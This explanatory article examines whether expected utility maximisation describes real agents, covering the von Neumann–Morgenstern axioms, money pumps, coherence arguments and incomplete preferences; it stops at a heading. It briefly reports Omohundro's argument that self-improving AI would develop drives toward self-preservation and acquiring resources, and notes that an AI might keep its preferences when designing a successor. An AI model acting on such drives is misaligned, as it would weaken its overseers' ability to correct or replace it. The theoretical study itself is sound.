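# Arguments that expected utility maximisation is a poor model of real intelligent systems

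## Expected utility maximisation and what it is used to model

Expected utility theory is the standard mathematical account of choice under uncertainty. It describes an agent with a utility function, which assigns each possible outcome a value on a single numerical scale. The agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Economists use the theory to model consumers and investors. Philosophers treat it as a standard for rational choice, and AI researchers use it to build systems and to forecast how more capable ones will behave.

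Critics answer that the systems people most want to understand do not fit this description. People, animals, markets and trained neural networks seem to have preferences that are incomplete, change over time, depend on what happened earlier, or come from several parts that disagree. How much this weakens the theory depends on what the theory requires and what it is used for.

### Choosing between lotteries

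The basic object of the theory is the lottery, an option that yields various outcomes with stated probabilities. A raffle ticket is a lottery, and so is a certain outcome, which has probability 1. An agent strictly prefers lottery A to lottery B, written A ≻ B, when it ranks A above B. It is indifferent between them, written A ~ B, when it ranks them equally, so that any small improvement to either one breaks the tie. The notation A ≽ B covers both cases and means that the agent finds A at least as good as B.

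The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses an example to show how preferences can be turned into numerical utilities. A traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. This ranking doesn't show whether she likes Bangkok nearly as much as Cardiff or barely more than Amsterdam. To find out, we can offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery over the other two cities, and vary the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent. If she is indifferent when the lottery gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has utility 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1.

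Now give her a new choice. Ticket X carries an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam. Ticket Y carries a 40% chance of Cardiff and a 60% chance of Amsterdam. Their expected utilities are:

EU(X) = 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.375

EU(Y) = 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4

An expected utility maximiser takes Y. This follows from the traveller's one earlier statement of indifference, although nobody had asked her about X or Y before. If she takes X instead, no assignment of utilities can fit her choices, because her indifference has already fixed where Bangkok's utility lies between those of the other two outcomes. In general, the expected utility of a lottery L that gives outcome Oₖ with probability pₖ is EU(L) = Σₖ pₖ u(Oₖ).

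The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary, much as the zero point and the size of a degree are arbitrary on a thermometer. If we multiply every utility by 4 and add 1, Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff get 1, 4 and 5. Ticket X then scores 2.5 and ticket Y 2.6, so the traveller still takes Y. Any function u′ = a·u + b, with a positive, represents the same preferences as u. No outcome therefore has an absolute amount of utility, and the numbers cannot be compared between people. Two travellers could give identical answers to every question of this kind even if one would be delighted to go to Cardiff and the other merely dislikes it least.

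Utility is also different from money and happiness. Someone who chooses a certain £400 over an even chance of £1,000 or nothing gives up £100 on average, but she can still be maximising expected utility if her utility for £400 is more than halfway between her utilities for nothing and for £1,000. The essay *VNM expected utility theory* (the initials stand for von Neumann and Morgenstern) calls this quantity "decision utility" to show that it describes an agent's decisions and does not measure its welfare.

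### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The example took for granted that the traveller judges lotteries by their averages. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern replaced that assumption with four conditions on preferences. Write pA + (1−p)C for the lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise, where A and C may themselves be lotteries. The four axioms are:

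- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A. The agent prefers one of the two or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Rankings do not run in circles.
- Independence: for any C and any p above 0, A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C. Mixing the same third lottery into both options, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking as it was.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, there is some probability p for which pA + (1−p)C ~ B. Some gamble between the better and the worse option exactly matches the one in the middle.

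By the theorem, an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that A ≽ B exactly when EU(A) ≥ EU(B). That function is unique except for its zero point and unit.

The proof works the same way as the traveller's example. Completeness and transitivity rank the outcomes from the worst, which gets utility 0, to the best, which gets utility 1. For every outcome in between, continuity guarantees a gamble between the best and the worst that the agent finds equally good, and the chance of the best outcome in that gamble is the outcome's utility. Independence implies that replacing each prize in a lottery with its matching gamble doesn't change the lottery's place in the ranking. After all the replacements, every lottery is a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, and its chance of the best outcome is its expected utility. Ticket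 X becomes a 37.5% chance of Cardiff and ticket Y a 40% chance, so the traveller chooses Y.

Some of the axioms seem more plausible than others. Continuity seems absurd to many people when they imagine risking death to gain $10, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. Whether completeness is plausible depends on what "preference" means. Many economists have held that a preference is just a disposition to choose, in which case completeness holds automatically, because an agent facing two options will end up with one of them. But if a preference is a judgement that one option is better, completeness can fail, because the agent may well have formed no judgement.

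The theorem also concerns lotteries whose probabilities are given, which is rare outside games of chance. A mountaineer, for example, has to estimate the chance of bad weather herself. In 1954 Leonard Savage proved a similar theorem, with more axioms, that derives both the agent's utilities and its degrees of belief from its preferences. His axioms include completeness, transitivity and a close relative of independence, so most criticisms of the simpler theorem also apply to his.

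### Four uses of one theory

People use this mathematics for at least four purposes, and evidence that is fatal to one of them may leave another untouched.

One use of expected utility maximisation is as a norm, under which a rational agent ought to have preferences that satisfy the axioms. Observed violations do not refute the norm, just as mistakes in long division do not refute arithmetic. The norm matters for the study of real systems mainly because some researchers expect capable systems to end up obeying it.

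The theory is also used to describe behaviour. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, write that it has been enormously successful in this role as the foundation of modern economics, and they trace its use into machine learning. The usual version there allows for error by making the probability that a person picks option c proportional to exp(β·EU(c)), where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 choice is random, and as β grows it approaches perfect maximisation. On the traveller's 0-to-1 scale, she picks ticket Y over ticket X about 56% of the time at β = 10 and about 92% at β = 100. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots, rests on a model of this type. People compare pairs of answers, and a program fits a reward score that would make their comparisons likely. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues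 object that people depart from the theory in systematic ways, for instance by reversing a choice when it is worded differently, and random noise around a single utility function does not reproduce that.

Expected utility maximisation is also used to predict how future AI systems will behave. Many AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems act on human values, have accepted that humans violate the theory but assumed that sufficiently advanced AI will conform to it. They usually argue that a system that violates the theory is vulnerable to a money pump, a series of individually acceptable trades that leaves it worse off. Experiments on humans cannot settle this prediction because it concerns systems that do not exist yet and the pressures that will shape them.

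Finally, someone who says that a system maximises expected utility may mean that it contains something like a table of utilities and consults it when it acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* distinguishes two ways of reading the formalism. One can take utilities and probabilities as basic and derive from them what to prefer, or take preferences as basic and derive the utilities. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem derives utilities from preferences. It guarantees that a suitable function exists, which is a fact about the pattern of choices and doesn't imply that anything in the agent stores or computes that function.

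A simple program can make the same choices as an expected utility maximiser without calculating expected utility. Suppose a booking system only ever chooses between Bangkok for certain and a gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and follows one instruction: take the gamble if the chance of Cardiff exceeds 75%, and otherwise book Bangkok. It stores no utilities and calculates no averages, but in every case it covers, its bookings match those of a maximiser with utilities of 0 for Amsterdam, 0.75 for Bangkok and 1 for Cardiff. An observer who saw only the bookings could not tell the two apart. If they are offered tickets X and Y instead, the maximiser takes Y, but the booking system has no instruction that applies. A good fit to past choices is therefore weak evidence of how a system makes decisions. Without knowing how it makes them, it is risky to extend the fit to new situations, as a prediction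 about future AI has to do.

### The critique in compact form

In December 2022 DragonGod, a pseudonymous contributor to the forum LessWrong, gathered the doubts about these uses in a post titled "Why The Focus on Expected Utility Maximisers?" DragonGod wrote it quickly, more as a question than a finished argument, and labelled it "Unsure". Several of its points are only a line long, but the post outlines most of the later dispute.

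The central complaint, as DragonGod put it, is that a utility function seems to require a total and static ordering of preferences, in which every pair of options is ranked and the rankings never change. Humans, animals and existing AI systems do not seem to have such an ordering. DragonGod drew on the alignment researcher John Wentworth, who had argued that a group of subagents can avoid exploitation without sharing a single utility function. Such a group is a better model than a single maximiser when a hidden internal variable affects the system's choices, or when its preferences are path dependent, meaning that they depend on how it reached its present situation.

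A further complaint is about origins. Evolution produced humans, who pursue goals very capably and are not expected utility maximisers. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding some of its behaviour, strengthens particular actions in particular situations, and DragonGod saw no reason why the result should be a system that maximises reward or any other single quantity. The post cites shard theory, a conjecture that such training leaves a network with many separate values, each active only in certain contexts. DragonGod suspected that a generally capable expected utility maximiser might arise only if someone designed one on purpose, which nobody knows how to do. The post added that the most capable AI systems of the day were not agents at all. That point has dated, since companies now deploy language models as agents on long tasks, though acting as an agent and maximising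 one utility function are different things. (DragonGod still regarded AI as an existential threat, for reasons that do not need the theory.)

Two commenters defended the theory in ways that deserve weight. One observed that researchers have no good formal theory of goal-directed systems weaker than expected utility maximisation, and so do not know how to reason about them. The other argued that a maximiser comes closer than any known alternative to being stable when it can inspect and rewrite itself, so it is a natural starting point for thinking about very advanced AI even if nothing like it exists today. Both commenters defend the theory's value as an idealisation, and the self-rewriting argument also gives some support to the prediction. Neither disputes DragonGod's assessment of how well the theory describes humans and current networks.

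The demand for a total and static ordering comes only partly from the theorem, which requires the ordering to be total but not static. Completeness and transitivity together require all lotteries to fall into one ranking, with ties allowed. But the axioms constrain a single set of preferences and don't refer to time or the past. Suppose the traveller prefers Bangkok to Cardiff on Monday and Cardiff to Bangkok on Friday. Her preferences on each day can satisfy all four axioms, with a different utility function for each day. The same goes for a traveller who prefers whichever of two tickets she has held longer. Either traveller violates the axioms only if we assume that a single ranking governs all her choices and that "Cardiff" names the same outcome whatever the day and whatever came before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry makes a related distinction between static decision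 problems, which concern one choice at one time, and sequential ones, in which earlier choices lead to later ones.

People add the extra assumptions when they apply the theorem to a system that makes many choices. In reward learning, a company that fits one function to comparisons pooled from many people and occasions assumes that the preferences behind those comparisons do not vary. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) describes current methods of fine-tuning language models as still treating preferences "as if they were homogeneous and static". The standard set-up in reinforcement learning assumes that a whole history of states s and actions a can be scored as a sum of separate rewards, U = Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ), so the route to a state can matter only if the description of the state records it.

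The case for expecting maximisers in the future depends on a similar step. Schwarz, in *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?*, divides a familiar version of the argument into two parts. The first is the theorem, which links failure to maximise with violation of the axioms. The second is the claim that anyone who violates the axioms is disposed to make sequences of choices that are sure to leave them worse off than they could have been. This second claim needs further premises about what the agent foresees, what it remembers and whether its desires stay the same.

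## The argument that capable agents must maximise expected utility

The usual case for expecting future AI systems to maximise expected utility is known as the coherence argument. Money pumps are part of it, but it relies on the broader idea of a dominated strategy, which is a course of action that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. In steps, it runs:

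1. If no utility function represents an agent's choices as maximising expected utility, the agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently capable AI systems will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So some utility function will represent their choices as maximising expected utility.

The first premise sounds like a theorem, and many writers have presented it as one. The second is a forecast about technology.

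### Vulnerabilities and self-improvement

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro gave an early version of the argument in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007). He conceded that the rational agent of economics is a poor model of human behaviour, but predicted that it would describe AI much better. Nobody can assume that a system built from neural networks or evolutionary algorithms will obey a list of axioms, so it is more persuasive to show that disobeying them creates what he called vulnerabilities, which use up the system's resources with no benefit from its own point of view. Someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco and Palo Alto to Berkeley has a vulnerability, and will waste time and fuel driving in circles.

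Evolution removes vulnerabilities too, but only in situations that animals meet. Omohundro remembered a male bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours, every day for a month. Shiny bumpers had played no part in the bird's evolution, so evolution had not selected against this behaviour. He argued that a self-improving AI would look for its own weaknesses and repair them, including those that no situation had yet exposed. In a related paper, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), he concluded that self-improvement makes systems converge on the design described in von Neumann's economics. He went on to derive drives towards self-preservation and acquiring resources, which is why the argument matters to people who worry about AI.

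### A money pump with prices

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives a fuller example of circular preferences in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). A university dean in 1955 has three contracts for a new recruit. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B is an associate professorship at $5,500 and C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. The recruit prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank costs her only $500. But she prefers C to A, because the extra $1,000 outweighs the higher rank.

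She starts with A. She pays the dean a $20 bribe to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and a third $20 to swap B for A. She wanted each trade, but she ends up with her original contract and $60 less. Ten rounds would cost her $600. No utility function fits her preferences, because it would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A). If she wouldn't pay $20 for one of the swaps, the dean can lower his price, as long as she would pay something for each.

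The recruit could defend herself by looking ahead. Suppose the dean announces all three swaps beforehand, with the first two free and the last costing $20. She can see that if she accepted the second swap, she would hold B and then pay $20 to get A. She likes having A and $20 less than she likes having C with her money intact. So she takes C and stops, and the dean makes no money.

Gustafsson answers with a schedule that defeats foresight. The recruit holds A, and the dean will make three offers in order, ending the meeting as soon as she accepts one:

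- Keep A and pay $20.
- Swap A for B, free of charge.
- Swap A for C, free of charge.

If she refuses all three offers, she keeps A and pays nothing. But she knows that she would accept the last offer, because she prefers C to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and she would take B. So if she refuses the first offer, she will end up with B. She would rather have A at a cost of $20, so she pays for a contract she already had. With more rounds, Gustafsson raises the amount she pays above $1,000,000.

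The argument assumes that at each stage the recruit considers only what she can still get. If she could commit herself to refusing every offer, she would keep A without paying anything, though Gustafsson argues that such resolve has its own problems. The pump also rules out less than the transitivity axiom does, because it works only against cycles of strict preference. Suppose someone prefers A to B and B to C but has no preference between A and C. If she is indifferent, an exploiter can charge her $1 to move from C to B and $1 to move from B to A, then pay her $1 to go back to C, and keep the remaining dollar. But she may instead have a preferential gap, a lack of preference that some small improvements to either option do not break. Then the extra dollar may not be enough to make her go back to C, and the exploiter could not repeat the cycle.

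### What the cited theorems prove

Circular preferences are the simplest case. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, extended the reasoning to quantities of goods. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, three apples fewer than she started with. She bought oranges at 4 apples each and sold them at 2 and 3, so no single exchange rate fits all her trades.

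Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI alignment research, presented such cases as glimpses of "a large family of coherence theorems" that all point to expected utility. In a footnote to the essay, he made the weaker claim that the examples are "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist". *Coherence theorems*, a reference page on Arbital, the website that first commissioned the essay, describes the first premise as something that "we might be able to prove". Other writers, including some critics, were less careful. *AI prediction case study 5* disputes Omohundro's forecast but credits von Neumann and Morgenstern with proving that anyone who fails to maximise expected utility is exploitable.

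In February 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley reviewed the results that people had cited for the first premise, in "There are no coherence theorems", and found that none of them states it.

| Result | What it establishes | Why it does not yield the first premise |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem | Preferences over lotteries fit a utility function exactly when they satisfy the four axioms | It has no bearing on losses or dominated strategies |
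| Savage's theorem | A similar result that also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences | Same reason |
| Bolker–Jeffrey theorem | Another result of this kind, for preferences over propositions | Same reason |
| Dutch book arguments | A bookmaker can guarantee a profit from an agent exactly when its degrees of belief break the rules of probability | They constrain beliefs and leave preferences free |
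| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | It concerns neither preferences nor losses |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probabilities, all above zero | It assumes complete and transitive preferences from the start |

The last of these comes closest, and a small example shows how it works. A walker has to pack before she knows the weather. A raincoat is worth 8 to her in rain and 6 in sunshine, a sunhat 2 and 10, and a thin jacket 4 and 7. If she tosses a coin to choose between the raincoat and the sunhat, she gets 5 on average in rain and 8 in sunshine. That beats the jacket in both kinds of weather, so packing the jacket is a dominated strategy. It also never maximises expected utility, because the raincoat does better whenever the chance of rain is above 20% and the sunhat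 does better whenever it is below 60%. The complete class theorem extends this link between undominated strategies and expected utility maximisation to decision problems in general.

But the example began with the walker's scores. If she had no view on how being dry compares with being cool, she would have no scores to average, and the theorem would not apply to her. Completeness and transitivity are much of what the coherence argument is supposed to establish, so a theorem that assumes them cannot support that argument's first premise.

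Money-pump arguments could in principle supply the missing axioms. Gustafsson defends completeness, transitivity and independence with money pumps, and continuity with an argument that is almost a money pump. Thornley replied that these arguments rely on substantial premises about how agents plan, so their conclusions are not theorems. Gustafsson was also asking what rationality requires rather than what AI systems will do. Thornley pointed to a footnote in which Gustafsson explains that the arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so they do not apply to an agent with preferential gaps. The defence of all four axioms therefore depends on the money pump for completeness, which Thornley argued an agent can avoid by keeping track of the options it has turned down.

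### Two replies to the audit

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that Thornley was reading the phrase "coherence theorem" too strictly, since every theorem has assumptions and English summaries leave some of them out. Shah offered a small theorem of his own that draws a conclusion about preferences from the absence of money pumps. Suppose an agent has a price, positive or negative, for switching from any possible world to any other. If nobody can make a profit by moving it through a series of worlds and back to where it started, then its preferences contain no cycles.

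Thornley accepted the theorem but denied that it was the one the argument needs, because it rules out cycles without producing a utility function. As Shah acknowledged, it also assumes completeness, since an agent with a price for every switch has no gaps in its preferences. By the end, the two agreed about the mathematics and disagreed mainly about whether earlier writers had made a mistake. Shah also thought that coherence theorems cannot show that AI is dangerous unless someone first explains why the AI would have goals. Shah's point about summaries is fair, but completeness is a bad assumption to leave out, because critics of expected utility theory reject it.

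Yudkowsky tried to restore the assumption with two money pumps, one for transitivity and one for completeness, and then applied the complete class theorem to any agent that neither pump can exploit. He argued that an agent with no preference between two goods will let an exploiter swap them in whichever direction completes the pump. This would repair the first premise if both pumps worked. Thornley answered that the transitivity pump rules out only cycles and that agents can avoid the completeness pump. Yudkowsky also asked for a concrete example of a powerful agent that is incoherent but undominated. He said that without one, Thornley might as well point to a rock, which nobody can exploit because it wants nothing.

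A later attempt, John Wentworth's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), uses a simpler setting in which each action leads to exactly one next state. The agent cares only about the state of the world at some final time, which excludes agents that care how that state is reached.

### Avoiding losses and taking every gain

During the exchange with Thornley, Yudkowsky remarked that an agent can be dominated by forgoing free money as well as by having money pumped out of it. Two cases from Yudkowsky's essay illustrate the difference. Suppose an agent gives a coin a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails. Someone offers it 0.8 apples if the coin lands heads and 0.8 apples if it lands tails, in exchange for 1 apple now. The agent values the offer at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, accepts, and loses a fifth of an apple for certain. Now suppose its probabilities add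 up to only 0.9, and someone offers it 1.1 apples however the coin lands, again in exchange for 1 apple. It values this offer at 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 apples and refuses. It keeps what it had but forgoes a certain gain of a tenth of an apple.

An agent can easily avoid being pumped without having a utility function. Suppose Alice accepts a trade only if she ends up with at least as much of every fruit, so no series of trades can leave her with less than she started with. One grocer offers her 2 oranges for an apple, and another offers her an apple for 1 orange. She refuses both because each would leave her with less of one fruit, although the two trades together would have given her a free orange. No exchange rate explains both refusals, since the first implies that an apple is worth at least 2 oranges to her and the second implies that it is worth at most 1.

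The stronger condition is that the agent never passes up a gain it could have had without giving up anything else it wants. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Robert, a hospital administrator who has $100 million and cares only about how many lives he saves. He can train nurses in hygiene for $10,000 and save 100 lives, buy a dialysis machine for $100,000 and save 3, or pay $1 million for a liver transplant that saves 1. If he pays for the transplant and skips the other two, nobody has exploited him, and he has saved a child. But the training and the dialysis machine together would have saved 103 lives for about a ninth of the money.

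Now suppose Robert can make no such improvement. Then there must be some price per life for which he has bought everything cheaper, except items too large for his remaining money, and nothing more expensive. He doesn't need to have a price in mind. If he accepts everything below $500,000 a life and rejects everything above $600,000, any figure in between fits. The same reasoning works if he values children and old people differently. If he can divide his spending finely enough, and no rearrangement would save more people in one group without saving fewer in the other, then some pair of weights makes his budget the best available, and those weights are effectively a utility function.

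So the stronger condition is the one that leads to a utility function. It assumes that there are things the agent always wants more of, and it requires the agent to treat all its decisions as parts of one plan. Robert might waste nothing within any single year yet favour children one year and the old the next. Each year's budget would fit some set of weights, and the waste would appear only when someone added the two years together. Similarly, a system that nobody has managed to money-pump may just be cautious about trading.

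### How much coherence to expect

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2023) examines the forecast in the second premise. He asks only whether people could usefully model an advanced system as a maximiser, whatever goes on inside it. For that purpose, he suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds. He finds the gap in the first premise at continuity instead. Suppose a system prefers A to B and B to C, but will never accept any risk of C to get A. It will pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of C, and the same amount to remove a one-in-a-billion risk. The system gets something for its penny each time, so it suffers no guaranteed loss, though the payments may look foolish. An AI that regarded the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad might behave like this.

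Bales then argues that a system benefits less than it seems from making itself immune to money pumps. A pump does harm only if somebody knows the system's preferences, wants to exploit them and is in a position to do so. Such a person could usually exploit the system in another way, since satisfying the axioms doesn't protect it against fraud or against a trader who understands the stock market better. Removing inconsistencies also takes effort that the system could have spent learning about the stock market. Exact maximisation is computationally intractable for an agent with a detailed picture of the world, although approximations may be feasible.

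An AI with cyclic preferences could have reason to keep them. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is designing a successor with no cycles. The successor must lack at least one of these preferences, and might prefer A to C. It would then use resources to replace C with A, even though its designer prefers C.

Bales also points to company boards, which face fierce competition and still decide by majority vote. With three directors, one majority can prefer X to Y, another Y to Z, and a third Z to X, even if each director's ranking is consistent. Boards can limit the damage by refusing to reopen a settled question, so the example shows only that an organisation can have cyclic preferences and prosper, not that cycles are harmless. Bales concludes that the disadvantages of full immunity to exploitation probably outweigh its benefits. He expects the pressure for competence to bring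 AI systems closer to maximising mainly in situations that they meet often and where exploitation is a serious risk. Even then, the model is informative only if we know something about the system's utility function, because any behaviour fits some utility function.

Two years earlier Katja Grace, a researcher at the forecasting project AI Impacts, had defended a similarly modest conclusion in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), against people who thought that coherence arguments imply nothing about behaviour. She claimed that incoherence creates pressure towards coherence, because an incoherent system or its makers may have reason to reform it, and more coherent competitors may displace it. She imagines an assistant program that offers $5 a week for a gym membership, agrees to pay $7 for one that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using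 the gym only in the evenings. Its user now pays $6 for something no better than the $5 membership. An observer could invent a utility function that favours this sequence, but if the program in fact wants its user to have both a good membership and more money, and weighs the two differently in each comparison, it has a reason to change. Grace expects such changes to be small. A system that sometimes values a red ball at 10 blue balls and sometimes at 15 will probably settle on something like 12, and will then pursue much the same ends with less waste.

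Grace does not claim to know how strong the pressure is. She notes that humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years, but that computers have quickly matched other abilities that took humans that long to develop. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Grace, lists conditions under which the pressure would change a system from within. The system must be able to detect the inconsistency, and the likely losses must be large enough to make fixing it a priority. It must respond by changing its preferences rather than concluding that losing the money was fine because every trade was good. It must also be able to change them. Where developers control the training, similar conditions apply to them, and they will probably correct the inconsistencies that harm them or their customers and overlook many others.

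These views lead to different expectations about real systems. If Omohundro is right, violations of the axioms should become rarer in all situations, including ones no system has met, as systems get better at inspecting and changing themselves. Yudkowsky makes the slightly weaker prediction that a very capable system will look coherent to humans, who may be unable to spot its remaining mistakes. On Bales's account, a system should be coherent in some situations and not in others. An AI trader might quote consistent prices in a market full of rivals looking for errors, and still make circular choices among pizza toppings. Grace predicts that systems will become more coherent but not how quickly, so a capable but incoherent system would be evidence against her view only if it had the motive and the means to reform itself. Thornley's position allows for a system that never pursues a dominated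 strategy and still has no utility function. To detect such a system, an experimenter would have to find two options between which it has no preference, improve one slightly, and see whether it now prefers the improved option.

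## Incomplete preferences and the evidence for them in people

Many critics find completeness the hardest axiom to accept, and the theory's founders had doubts about it too. Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that it might be more realistic to allow for someone who can neither say which of two options she prefers nor say that they are equally desirable. In 1962 the mathematician Robert Aumann wrote that all the axioms misdescribe real life, but that completeness is hard to accept even as a standard of rationality.

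It is hard to tell whether people have incomplete preferences, because someone whose preferences don't rank two options can look just like someone who slightly prefers one or values them equally.

### The small-improvement test

Thornley uses an example to distinguish indifference from a preferential gap. Someone can have either a Fabergé egg, which is a jewelled Russian ornament, or her long-lost wedding album, and she prefers neither to the other. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar bill to the egg would make her choose the egg. But she may still prefer neither, in which case she has a preferential gap. By contrast, she is indifferent between two pots that each hold ten dollar bills, so an extra dollar in one pot would make her prefer it.

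A gap has limits. If someone adds enough money to the egg, she will take it, so the test uses only small improvements.

If the extra dollar makes no difference, no utility function represents her preferences. Call the egg A, the egg with the dollar A+, and the album B. A utility function would need:

- u(A+) > u(A), because she would rather have the extra dollar.
- u(A) = u(B), because she prefers neither the egg nor the album.
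- u(A+) = u(B), because the dollar made no difference.

The last two lines imply that u(A+) = u(A), which contradicts the first. The argument involves no probabilities, so her attitude to risk cannot remove the contradiction.

Chambers, Melkonyan and Quiggin (2017), in *Incomplete Variational Preferences*, show how to measure the width of a gap in someone's preferences. In their example, an investor holds an asset that pays $1 whatever happens, and considers another that pays either $2 or nothing. She finds the risky asset at least as good as the safe one only if 50 cents is added to it, and the safe asset at least as good as the risky one only if 50 cents is taken off the risky one. In the one-dollar band between those points, she finds neither asset at least as good as the other. If her preferences were complete, the two points would coincide. Reluctance to part with something one already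 owns can produce a similar band, so the measurement alone does not prove that preferences are incomplete.

### Incomparable, undecided or unknown

One explanation for a gap in someone's preferences is that the values at stake cannot be compared. The philosopher Joseph Raz treated failing the small-improvement test as the sign of such cases. Options A and B fail the test if neither is better than the other and an improved version of A, called A+, is better than A but not better than B. A and B then cannot be equally good, because if they were, A+ would also be better than B.

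Ruth Chang, another philosopher, accepts that pattern but argues that the options can still be comparable, through a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good, which she calls parity. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo, for example, seems the more creative, and a slight improvement in one of them would not change that. Suppose a line of sculptors runs from Michelangelo down to a hopeless one, each slightly less creative than the one before. Mozart is clearly more creative than the hopeless sculptor, so those two are comparable. Chang claims that a slight change in talent cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. If so, Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the line, including Michelangelo, although none of the three usual relations holds between him and Michelangelo.

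Critics reply that reasoning by small steps is unreliable, because it would also prove that a heap of sand remains a heap however many grains are removed one at a time. Chang and her critics disagree about the nature of value, but a person whose choices reflect either parity or incomparability will have preferential gaps, so no single scale can represent her preferences.

A gap may also mean that the person hasn't worked out what she prefers. Aumann pointed out that some choices are too complex for intuition and others too hypothetical to be worth settling. He imagined someone who prefers cocoa to a lottery with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, and prefers the lottery if the chances are reversed, but will not name the probability at which she would switch. More thought might close this gap. The economist Amartya Sen called gaps from limited information "tentative" and gaps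 from unresolved conflicts of value "assertive".

The remaining explanation is that a complete ranking exists but nobody has found it. An observer who has asked too few questions will not know many of a person's definite preferences, and people may not know all of their own. Similarly, someone looking at two distant hills may be unable to tell which is higher, even after a pebble is placed on top of one, though their heights have a definite order. The small-improvement test cannot rule out this epistemic explanation, because ignorance of an exact ranking would produce the same result as incomplete preferences.

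Chang replies that in some comparisons the person isn't missing any information. If someone sips a coffee and a jasmine tea and finds that neither tastes better to her, she is the authority on how they taste to her, and a slightly more fragrant tea may still not taste better to her than the coffee. This reply is less convincing for the egg and the album, where the better choice may depend on how the chooser will feel in ten years.

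But ignorance does not make her an expected utility maximiser. A maximiser who is unsure how she will feel averages over the possibilities, and an extra dollar raises the average for the egg. If the dollar does not affect her choice, she isn't choosing by such an average. The epistemic reading supports the theory as a description only if her choices follow the hidden ranking at least roughly, so that an observer can treat departures from it as noise.

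### Several utility functions in place of one

Much of the mathematics survives without completeness. Aumann showed that one can still find a utility function that gives a higher expected utility to whichever lottery the agent prefers. The reverse no longer holds, so a higher number doesn't imply a preference. In 2004 the economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved a fuller result, the expected multi-utility theorem. Suppose an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy transitivity, independence and a suitable form of continuity, and that it finds every lottery at least as good as itself. Then there is a set U of utility functions such that

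A ≽ B exactly when EU(A) ≥ EU(B) for every u in U.

The agent prefers one lottery to another when no function in the set ranks it lower and at least one ranks it higher. If the functions disagree, the agent has a gap. If the set contains only one function, the theorem reduces to von Neumann and Morgenstern's. (The same rule describes a committee that acts only when no member objects.)

Suppose another traveller also likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, but cannot say exactly where Bangkok falls between them. She would choose Bangkok over a ticket with a 60% chance of Cardiff, but would give it up for a ticket with a 90% chance, and she has no settled view in between. Amsterdam is the other possible outcome of these tickets and of each ticket below. Two utility functions together represent her preferences. Both give Amsterdam 0 and Cardiff 1, but one gives Bangkok 0.6 and the other 0.9.

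| Ticket | Expected utility if Bangkok is 0.6 | Expected utility if Bangkok is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| X: 50% chance of Bangkok | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Y: 40% chance of Cardiff | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Y+: 42% chance of Cardiff | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Z: 50% chance of Cardiff | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The two functions rank X and Y in opposite orders, so she has no preference between them. Both rank Y+ above Y, but they still rank X and Y+ in opposite orders, so her lack of preference is not indifference. Both rank Z above X, so she prefers Z. The model predicts that she will not take X when she can have Z, and makes no prediction about X and Y. With a single utility function, the earlier traveller's one statement of indifference was enough to predict that choice.

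The economist Truman Bewley proposed a similar rule for beliefs. A mountaineer might put the chance of a storm between 20% and 40% and refuse to be more exact. Under Bewley's rule, she has one utility function and a set of probabilities, and she prefers one plan to another only if its expected utility is higher for every probability in the set.

### What a forced choice hides

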